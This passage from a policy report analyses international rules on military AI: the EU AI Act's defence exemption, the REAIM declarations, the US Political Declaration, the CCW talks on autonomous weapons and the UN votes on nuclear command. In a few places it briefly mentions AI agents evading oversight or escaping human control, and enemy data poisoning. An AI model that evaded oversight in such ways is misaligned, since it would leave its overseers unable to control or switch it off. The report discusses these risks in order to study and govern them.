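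The EU's limited legal powers over defence have not kept it out of military AI entirely, because it can attach conditions to its funding even where it leaves its members' armies unregulated. Under the rules of its defence fund, adopted in 2021, it will not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people.

None of this explains the UN's choice. The General Assembly debates armaments every year, and it passed resolutions on military AI both before and after it restricted the panel and the Dialogue. A likelier explanation is that the restriction helped keep rival states involved. The Assembly adopted the civilian resolution without a vote, but the United States, Russia and Israel voted against the military one a few months later. A panel with a military mandate might well have met the same opposition, although the votes alone can't prove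 that avoiding it was the motive. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* similarly treats the exemptions in the Council of Europe treaty as the usual concessions needed to satisfy many nations.

Governments also have secrets to protect. The AI Act requires technical records that regulators can inspect, and it requires many high-risk systems to be registered in an EU database. An enemy would learn a lot from a list of what an army's software can recognise. But secrecy doesn't require a full exemption, since the Act already gives police and border agencies a non-public section of the database.

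The legislators' main argument on the merits was that armies already have their own law. Recital 24 calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. The idea goes back to a draft that Slovenia wrote while chairing the EU Council in 2021, quoted by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022).

The exemption makes some sense. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, which suits a bank's chatbot but would defeat the purpose of a decoy meant to fool an enemy radio operator. Humanitarian law was written for situations in which killing can be lawful, but it contains little about the Act's main concerns, such as training data, logs and the monitoring of software after delivery. Most of it also applies only in armed conflict, while the exemption applies in peacetime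 too and covers systems that have nothing to do with force. ARTICLE 19's *AI development for military, national security must uphold rights*, published while the Act was still under negotiation, objected that a law meant to set minimum safeguards across all sectors should not contain such an exemption.

### When soldiers and civilians share a model

All of these arguments are easier to make for a missile than for a language model. Pax Christi International argues that civilian and military AI now depend on largely the same computing infrastructure, models and expertise, so "only the intended use differs". If that is right, governments are applying civilian rules to only some uses of the same technology, and a flaw in a popular model could affect both a hospital and a military headquarters at the same time.

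Defenders of the division can reply that rules should govern how a technology is used, so the same technology may need different rules for civilian and military uses. According to Bruun and colleagues, many of the states that sent the UN secretary-general their views on military AI similarly wanted rules based on how armed forces apply AI, not on the technology itself.

Civilian rules can still make military AI safer, because an army that buys a commercial model benefits from any tests its developer had to run before selling it to the public. Those tests may help a lot with loss of control, since a tendency to evade oversight would probably show up in both settings. They help much less with targeting. The UN panel concluded that the "unit of evaluation must be the deployed system", including its tools, surroundings and users. Testing a model as an office assistant does not show how it will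 perform in a targeting system, with drone video coming in and an officer under fire. The army may also have retrained the model or removed some of its restrictions, and the AI Act exempts the army even then.

The division could still work if governments wrote equally serious rules for military AI. There are some signs of effort: in October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research prepared to launch a forum on military AI, as part of a new centre funded by all five major nuclear powers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the institute was also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that design such systems, and that its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The funding suggests that rivals will discuss military AI together when nobody asks them to accept limits. If governments keep defence out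 of the civilian bodies because other forums deal with it, and then oppose binding rules in those forums, the only constraints on their armies are the general law of war and their own voluntary commitments.

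## What do the declarations on military AI ask of states?

Governments that endorse the military AI declarations broadly agree that they should check new systems against the law, test them, train the people who use them and keep humans responsible for the results. Four of the five texts apply to nearly every military use of AI, so they mostly fill the coverage gap left by the civilian declarations. But many of the verbs in the military texts let a government endorse a measure without promising to carry it out, and most of the work would happen inside defence ministries, where outsiders can't see it.

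### The REAIM Call to Action (2023)

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from 100 countries attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023). The governments represented agreed on a text of 25 short paragraphs. It covers AI in "the military domain" (REAIM, 2023), a term broad enough to include both targeting software and spare-parts forecasts.

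In most of these paragraphs, the endorsers recognise, note or stress something. They come closest to a promise when they say they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They also reiterate the importance of human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". One government could take this to mean that software should run slowly enough for a tired officer to oversee it, and another that nobody should expect much oversight when decisions must be made in seconds.

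The rest of the text consists mainly of invitations to write national strategies, train personnel and exchange lessons. The wording is so soft that states hardly need escape clauses. The most obvious one, "bearing in mind national security considerations", qualifies a request that companies share their good practices. The endorsers left harder questions, such as how to define military AI, to a new Global Commission, which the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) announced at the same time.

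RSIS (2023) complained that merely inviting states to cooperate might be too weak for such an urgent issue. It suggested that participating countries should have drawn up roadmaps for the next summit to follow up. But the soft wording was useful, because China endorsed this text and has not endorsed a REAIM document since. The endorsers also acknowledged that states adopting AI late may be at a military disadvantage, while those adopting it without enough testing may cause inadvertent harm.

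### The Political Declaration (2023)

The United States launched its own declaration at the summit in The Hague, and other governments began endorsing it that November. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Its examples include "generating recommendations", so the definition covers decision-support systems. It also covers cyber tools, since an AI application may work "purely in the digital realm".

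Suppose an army buys software that finds rocket launchers in drone video and suggests which ones to strike. Under the ten measures, the army should give the program explicit, well-defined uses and test it rigorously within them for as long as it is in service. An officer who runs a program tested over open desert on video of a crowded city has gone beyond those uses. If the program keeps learning from new video, the army should monitor it to make sure its critical safety features still work.

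The ministry should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that the army uses the program lawfully. This measure is broader than the treaty duty to review new weapons because it can apply to targeting software even if a government's lawyers doubt that the software is a weapon. It is also weaker, because the government could take some other step instead of a review. The ministry should try to minimise unintended bias, and its own auditors should be able to inspect the program's data sources and design. The declaration does not give that access to anyone outside defence.

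Senior officials should oversee the program, because suggesting targets is surely a high-consequence application. The people who use it or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The army should also be able to detect and respond to unintended behaviour, for example by switching the system off. The two remaining measures are general. Armed forces should adopt these principles, and personnel should exercise "appropriate care".

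These measures apply to both of the military cases tested earlier against the Bletchley Declaration. The officer with a list of proposed targets should at least be trained to recognize when to distrust it, and the agent that ended up in a power station should have had defined limits and an off switch.

The states that endorsed the declaration want military AI used within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and want its users to make "appropriate context-informed judgments". A weapon that selects its own targets can meet both conditions if a trained commander decides to use it and is accountable for the result. The declaration does not use the phrase "human control".

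Each measure describes what states "should" do, but in the closing part the endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about their implementation. This commitment is firmer than any in the REAIM texts. It is still political and adds no new legal obligations, as *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, makes clear.

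The endorsers started to follow up on the declaration. In March 2024 the US State Department hosted a two-day meeting of 161 participants from 60 countries, where the endorsing states planned three working groups. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) lists Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as the groups' chairs.

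### The REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024)

The second REAIM summit, in Seoul, produced a text on AI in "every aspect of military affairs". REAIM (2024) made an advance by listing decision support for combat alongside AI-enabled weapons among the uses that might deserve most attention. The other uses it lists are cyber operations, electronic warfare (such as jamming an enemy's radar) and information operations.

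The Blueprint is the only REAIM text with a clause on nuclear weapons. Its endorsers want people to stay involved in, and in control of, every action essential to "informing and executing" a decision to use such weapons. The word "informing" extends the clause beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice that reach a leader beforehand.

The Blueprint's wording is much looser for other uses of force. It says states should maintain "appropriate human involvement", including appropriate "measures that relate to human judgement and control". Such measures need not ensure human control. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in its background to the third summit, attributed "meaningful human control" to the Blueprint, but the text does not use that stronger phrase.

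The endorsers committed only to "further discussions" on developing measures such as testing protocols, training programmes and national oversight. They also stressed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. Their least hedged statement is that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) called the text a step forward from The Hague but argued that it would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it.

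### The Paris declaration on human control (2025)

The declaration that France promoted at the Paris summit in February 2025 is far narrower than the other four. According to *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, France's submission to the UN secretary-general, the central pledge is that backers will not authorise an autonomous weapon to make a life-or-death decision while it operates totally outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

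The word "totally" weakens that pledge much as "as appropriate" would. An officer might send a drone to a particular valley for one hour and allow it to attack any tank it finds there. The drone picks the tank, but the officer set the place, the time and the kind of target, so his government could argue that the drone was never totally outside human control. The pledge also doesn't restrict the use of AI for decision support.

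France asks for more than this in the same submission, arguing that a commander must be able to use his own judgement, check whether an AI system's results are correct and consistent with orders, and set them aside if necessary. That would be useful guidance for the officer with the target list, but it is France's account of human control and doesn't bind the other backers.

France counts 28 signatories to this declaration. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, gives 26, most of them European. Romansky, an HCSS analyst, said that neither the declaration nor the summit's civilian statement established concrete governance measures.

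### The REAIM Pathways to Action (2026)

The A Coruña document is the most practical of the five. It was meant to turn the principles of the first two summits into procedures, and most of the result is in paragraphs 8 to 24. It has the same broad scope as its predecessors and only *invites* states to follow it.

Under the first few of these paragraphs, states should comply with humanitarian and human rights law throughout a system's life and build in safeguards from the earliest planning. States and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear responsibility for omissions as well as actions. For example, an officer who never opened the warning attached to a proposed target could not use his inaction as an excuse. A later paragraph calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare, in line with each state's existing obligations.

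The text is unusually direct about decision-support systems, which "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Like other declarations, it calls for an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, but it also lists what to weigh, including the operational context, the function, the system's capabilities, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Critics can use this list, since a government that had one exhausted analyst approve hundreds of strikes a night would find it hard to call that appropriate. But the text sets no minimum time or maximum workload, which would make such a practice even harder to defend. It also drops the Blueprint's reference to human control over the use of force.

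REAIM recommends a "structured training and familiarisation phase" before operational use, so that commanders and operators understand what a system can and can't do. States should "promote" robust testing, write it into their procurement rules and tie each system to the uses they have tested it for. Certification should follow "where appropriate". States should also "consider" assessing a system's legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessment as the system and the battlefield change.

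Several measures would create records for investigators. The document recommends audit trails, incident reporting and protection against data poisoning, in which an enemy plants false examples so that software learns the wrong lesson. It encourages clear chains of command and suggests digital forensics and reviews after operations. After a strike on the wrong house, investigators could use these records to establish what the program displayed, who approved the strike and how quickly. The document also recommends that each government name a national contact, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

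The measures between states are voluntary. Governments should share their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security". They could run joint exercises, consider crisis hotlines, help developing countries build expertise, and explore visits to each other's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". These conditions are understandable, since armies don't want rivals to see how their targeting software works.

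The endorsers named loss of control among the risks of military AI, along with miscalculation, bias and escalation. They also warned that AI could advance faster than the methods for making sure it is reliable, and mentioned artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) and "even Artificial Superintelligence", which would surpass people. But they agreed only to anticipate such advances. The Political Declaration, the American text of 2023, is still more useful for dealing with AI agents that escape human control, because it includes a measure on switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which the endorsers did not repeat.

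### What an outsider could check

A promise restrains a government more if others can check whether the government kept it. Outsiders can see part of most of the measures, usually a policy or a procedure, but not what soldiers and engineers do with it.

| Measure | An outsider could check | An outsider could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | Whether the state has a published review procedure | Whether it reviewed a particular system, and what it concluded |
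| Testing | Published testing policies and procurement rules | Test results, and whether units keep to the tested uses |
| Training | Published doctrine and course requirements | Whether operators question what the software proposes |
| Audit trails | Whether a policy requires them | The records themselves |
| Chain of command | Whether the state has named a responsible official | Who made the decision in a particular strike |
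| Information sharing | Whether the state has published or exchanged its policies | What it withheld for security reasons |
| Human judgement in decision support | Official policy on who must approve a strike | How carefully the person considered it |

The measures furthest from the battlefield are the easiest to check. Any journalist can find out whether a defence ministry has published AI principles or appointed a responsible AI officer, but a government can do both and still let its officers approve targets without looking at them. Some obligations cannot be checked until somebody defines them. "Appropriate care", for example, has no agreed meaning, so nobody can establish whether an operator exercised it.

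However, a military prosecutor or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could hold an army to account using audit trails that a foreign government will never see. The record-keeping measures could therefore do more good than their modest wording suggests, if a country has an institution willing to demand the records. They do little to reassure a rival, which has to trust that the other side is complying.

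### Who endorsed what

In the table below, "ministers" means a state adopted only the ministers' statement in Seoul, and a dash means its position is unconfirmed. The names for the Paris statement come from the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* and the Canadian Prime Minister's copy, and those for the Pathways come from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list.

| State | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris statement 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Call to Action 2023 | Political Declaration 2023 | Blueprint 2024 | Paris human control 2025 | Pathways 2026 |
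|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | – | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | – | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
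| Israel | Yes | Ministers | No | Yes | No | Yes | – | – | No |
| India | Yes | Ministers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | – | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes | Ministers | Yes | Yes | Absent | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Pakistan | No | No | No | – | – | No | – | – | Yes |

China and India have endorsed general texts much more readily than military ones. Britain declined to endorse either Paris text but endorsed all three REAIM documents and the Political Declaration, so it was not rejecting military commitments as such in Paris. Of these texts, Russia endorsed only the New Delhi one. TechSpot reported that the organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague and that Israel attended without signing.

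Support for the Political Declaration grew steadily for a year, from the 31 countries reported in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* to close to 60 in DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). The DailyAI article guessed that Israel and Ukraine had stayed out because both were using AI in their wars, but by October 2024 both had endorsed the declaration while still fighting. Israel and Ukraine either thought that their practice already met the ten measures or judged that endorsing them would have little effect on them.

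### Why support for REAIM fell

Counts of the countries that endorsed the first summit's Call to Action vary. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* that more than 60 had endorsed it. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reported that 96 countries sent government representatives to the Seoul summit, and South Korea's Foreign Ministry (2024) announced that 61 states supported the Blueprint.

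That was nearly two-thirds of those attending. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 attending, or about two-fifths, had endorsed the Pathways by the close. The total reached 40 by late February 2026, and the Spanish ministry's later list has 45. Late endorsements have made up part of the drop, but the Pathways still have well under the Blueprint's support.

Several delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of that relationship, made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, also described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants responsible limits but fears being the only one to keep them. That fear existed in 2024 too, but it probably mattered more in 2026 because the document was more specific.

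The list of endorsers offers some support for the transatlantic explanation. According to Bruun and colleagues, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia all co-sponsored the UN's December 2025 resolution on military AI, which the United States voted against. None of the five is on the Spanish list of endorsers more than two months later. As NATO members close to Russia, they have good reason not to irritate Washington. But they had just done so by co-sponsoring the resolution, and some may simply be slow to endorse, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

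RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and that the delay reduced momentum. It rejects the idea that the UN talks drew states away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

China's absence began earlier, with the 2024 Blueprint. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* linked that refusal to the Blueprint's nuclear clause and noted that the White House had already accused Beijing of refusing to reserve nuclear decisions for humans. The clause may explain China's decision in 2024, but it can't fully explain 2026, when China also stayed out of the Pathways, which have no nuclear clause. The United States endorsed the Blueprint but rejected the Pathways after a new administration had taken office.

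The two governments have since found some common ground outside REAIM. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described is looser than the Pathways, because a person can be involved in a decision without exercising judgement over it.

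Kenya, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the Pathways, announced in June 2026 that it would hold the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) treats as an open question whether the summits should keep producing outcome documents. A fourth text could attract even fewer endorsers than the third, while a summit without one could focus on how far states have carried out the existing three.

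## What have UN talks settled on autonomous weapons and nuclear command?

UN talks have settled much of the wording of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, but not whether it will be binding. Any government in those talks, held in Geneva, can block an agreement, whereas a government that dislikes a REAIM document can only decline to endorse it. The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on nuclear command, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

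### How the expert group works

In 2016, the members of the CCW, an arms convention that decides by consensus, set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts speak for their governments, so the meetings are more like a negotiation than a scientific panel.

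In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a list of voluntary guidelines, so the group could draft rules for years without agreeing whether they would be binding.

The Netherlands chaired the group and kept a "rolling text", a draft it revised from session to session. The number of countries ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

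Under the consensus rule, nobody votes, and a text goes forward only if no member objects. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government can therefore accept a paragraph and later reopen it because it dislikes a different one. The rule favors vague wording, which each side can read in its own way, and restatements of existing law, which are hard to oppose. It also gives great power to any member still objecting on the last night. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

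There is still a serious case for requiring consensus. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the armies most likely to field autonomous weapons. Even a weak text that they accept gives other governments something to hold them to.

### Which weapons would count

Any later rule would cover only the weapons that fit the definition, so governments argued over it almost word by word. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without its operator stepping in, and the engagement must be of a kind that "results in loss of life".

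The three verbs are joined by "and", so a machine has to do all three to qualify. The Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, have long used shorter definitions without "identify". The extra verb could matter if, for example, an analyst identifies every vehicle in a valley as hostile and a drone then chooses which of them to hit. The drone is autonomous under the shorter definitions, but under the longer one its owner could argue that it isn't, because a person did the identifying.

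The December 2025 draft closed a related loophole by counting a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of its target. An officer who told a drone to attack any tank it found could not exempt the drone by claiming that he had chosen the tank. Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve stays outside the definition because a person intervenes before anyone fires.

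The word "lethal" comes from the group's name and mandate. The objection to it is that lethality describes the result of an attack, not how a weapon works, since the same drone can kill a tank's crew or hit an empty tank. The ICRC mostly leaves out "lethal" and writes of "autonomous weapon systems", as does the UN guidance that Jurist cites. The December draft kept the word but removed most of its effect by including systems even if an army used them only to damage objects or injure people.

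In September the group added loss of life to the definition. A drone that can kill presumably still counts when it hits an empty truck, because the test is what the system can do. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles is harder to classify. Its owner now has a better argument for excluding it, since missiles carry no crew, but the gun could kill the crew of an aircraft it mistook for a missile.

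The word "combination" causes a different problem. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same thing but avoids terms that delegations understood differently. The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a modern network, one sensor might spot a target, a second confirm it and the closest launcher fire at it, and the parts may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could then cover any component that could contribute, and states might have to put equipment that is not a weapon through the legal review required for new weapons. Sari thinks it is unclear whether governments intended this.

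If he is right, the definition also covers some decision support software. A program that ranks targets for an officer is outside it, but the same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon if the army connects it directly to a launcher and removes the officer.

### Bans, limits and human control

The December 2025 draft would prohibit states from using some autonomous weapons and limit how they use the rest.

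The first tier covers systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that an army could not otherwise use in compliance with humanitarian law. An army may not direct a system at civilians, or use one if the army cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. States would also refrain from making or acquiring systems that cannot comply, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures. Existing law prohibits nearly all of these uses. The clause on anticipating effects adds the most, because it gives military lawyers a basis for asking engineers whether they can anticipate what a system will do.

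The second tier is based on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that accommodates different positions. The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control", while American officials have long preferred "judgment". "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of supervision vary, so a ship's gun on the open sea may need less than a drone over a town.

The draft is more concrete about what this involves than any of the declarations. An officer who sends a drone to a valley for an hour to attack any tank it finds has limited the place, the time and the type of target, as the draft recommends. Under the draft, he should also consider limiting the number of attacks, and a human should assess the legal obligations. The drone should not be able to change its mission significantly by learning as it flies, and the army should be able to deactivate it in time. Most of these measures are worded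 as what states "should" do, while the bans use the word "prohibited".

The remaining provisions include legal reviews, realistic testing, training, measures against automation bias and investigations of possible violations. The United States and Israel had already accepted most of these in the non-binding Political Declaration of 2023. Their resistance in Geneva therefore seems to be less about these measures than about making them legally binding and about the few limits that would go further.

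The ICRC wants two such limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously risk violating the law, because they might attack civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warned that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

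The second proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of commuters again by the time the weapon strikes. This risk is much lower with a tank. Under the December draft, states were to restrict use to "military objects", which the ICRC treats as an earlier version of its proposal. That limit had disappeared by July 2026.

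An army could object that soldiers on foot are lawful targets and that many legitimate objectives, such as a bridge the enemy is using, are not military by nature. These are real drawbacks, and they arise because these two proposals, unlike most of the draft, would change what armies may do.

### What the group removed in September

The ICRC nevertheless called the July 2026 draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and urged governments not to weaken it. The ICRC singled out the draft's definition, its detailed measures on human control, and its requirement that the weapons' functions be adequately predictable and reliable.

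According to a *Washington Post* report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards from the draft, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that their diplomats deleted the wording on "predictable and reliable" operation during the final 15 hours. The *Post* relied on anonymous sources, so who demanded what is uncertain, but the ICRC's paper confirms that wording on predictability was in the draft a few weeks earlier.

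There is a case for at least one of the deletions. If a person had to review every target before a strike, the weapon would hardly be autonomous, so a strictly worded requirement could have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons. Removing the reference to predictability is harder to defend, because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do can't judge whether an attack would be lawful.

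Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the final report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was enough to start negotiations. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was to decide in November whether to start them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed in October that states negotiate a protocol, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. A clear majority backed the proposal at the start of the week. Seven countries wanted to finish within one year. According to Jurist, the seven that led the campaign for a binding protocol were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

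*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then shrank. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on corridor conversations between delegates, but the last line of his account matches Jurist's description of the draft final document.

| Date in 2026 | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
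| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft this instrument, and states have nothing to endorse or violate until it does. Whether the instrument will be legally binding is still undecided, and any government can block a binding version.

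Accounts differ on who was most to blame. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, emphasises Russian opposition. The Swissinfo article excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singles out the United States. Both countries opposed a treaty mandate, but in Løvold's account it was Russia that held out in the last hours, against both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

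The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The description is fair in that the group must now produce an instrument, whereas its previous task was to formulate elements of one. But the new mandate, like the 2023 one, leaves the nature of the instrument open, so states have not moved in three years on the question that divides them most.

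The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited its earlier paper asking for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Its legal argument has some force, because every government in the talks accepts that humanitarian law applies and much of the draft repeats that law. A protocol that only restated existing law would add little.

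Most participating governments replied that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. An officer who aims a gun can judge the expected civilian harm when he fires, but one who releases an autonomous weapon has to judge it before he knows which target the weapon will choose or who will be nearby. The law requires him to take feasible precautions but doesn't specify how long the weapon may operate or how large an area it may cover. A conscientious commander might work out sensible limits from this general duty, as Russia's position assumes, but supporters of a treaty don't want to depend on every commander doing so.

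The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots complained that the diluted mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, pointed out that armies are already deploying the technology. Before the conference, the coalition had called any mandate for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". States accepted such a mandate, perhaps because they would otherwise have left Geneva with none.

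Løvold concludes that states that want strong rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did that with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, producing two treaties that the United States and Russia never joined.

### What the votes in New York add

General Assembly votes give a better idea of how many governments support each position, because no single state can block a resolution there. The First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

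| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI | Full Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | Full Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Five countries opposed the October 2026 resolution: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which is almost exactly what Russia refused to accept three weeks later.

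But the 163 votes for that sentence can't all be counted as support for a treaty, because a government that wants voluntary guidelines could vote for it too, since guidelines are also an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference, gives a better measure of support for binding rules. Its count, just over half of the UN's members, is a little generous, since Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

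Campaigners also cite public opinion. Løvold reports that 94 per cent of Britons surveyed in October 2026 for the Future of Life Institute, which advocates a treaty, wanted a treaty to control AI weapons. But respondents sacrifice nothing by supporting "control" in general, and their support is weak evidence of which weapons they would want their own army to give up.

The military AI resolution covers the uses that the CCW leaves out, such as decision support. It led to the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, where delegates shared views but did not negotiate rules. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats these exchanges as a new forum for discussing norms on military AI. The UN therefore has a detailed draft on weapons that choose their own targets, but nothing comparable on software that proposes targets for people to approve.

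### Nuclear command

The third resolution of December 2025 concerns the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications systems. These systems include the sensors that warn of an attack, the links that carry orders and the tools that help officers prepare options.

The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although in 2022 they had jointly pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The REAIM Blueprint later used the same words. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

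The 2022 pledge is stronger than the American-Chinese understanding because it also covers the information that leads to a launch decision. Suppose a program analyses satellite data and warns, with 95 per cent confidence, that missiles are on their way. A president then has a few minutes to decide. If he orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the American-Chinese understanding requires, but he may have had no way to question the 95 per cent figure. Under the 2022 pledge, a person should also control how the warning is produced and checked, at least if that step counts as critical.

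The three governments' votes are less contradictory than they look. They promised to control certain actions, not to keep AI out of the systems around them. They may well want AI in those systems, because software that detects a communications fault or a false alarm could make an accidental war less likely. It is easier for them to support a pledge that leaves such uses open than a resolution that treats them mainly as risks.

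They probably also cared about who would interpret the commitment. Under their own pledge, they decide which actions are critical and how much to disclose about some of their most secret systems. A General Assembly resolution would not bind them either, but more than a hundred countries without nuclear weapons could use its agreed text to question them each year. Many of those countries want nuclear weapons abolished and are unlikely to be satisfied with an assurance that a human will give the order to use them.

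These motives are inferences from the texts and the three governments' interests, but they fit the votes better than the idea that the three want machines to launch missiles. Voting against the resolution did not break the 2022 pledge, but outsiders cannot inspect the systems to find out whether the three are keeping it. The American-Chinese understanding is no easier to check, and one of the two leaders who reached it left office two months later.

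## How does United States military AI policy compare with what it endorsed?

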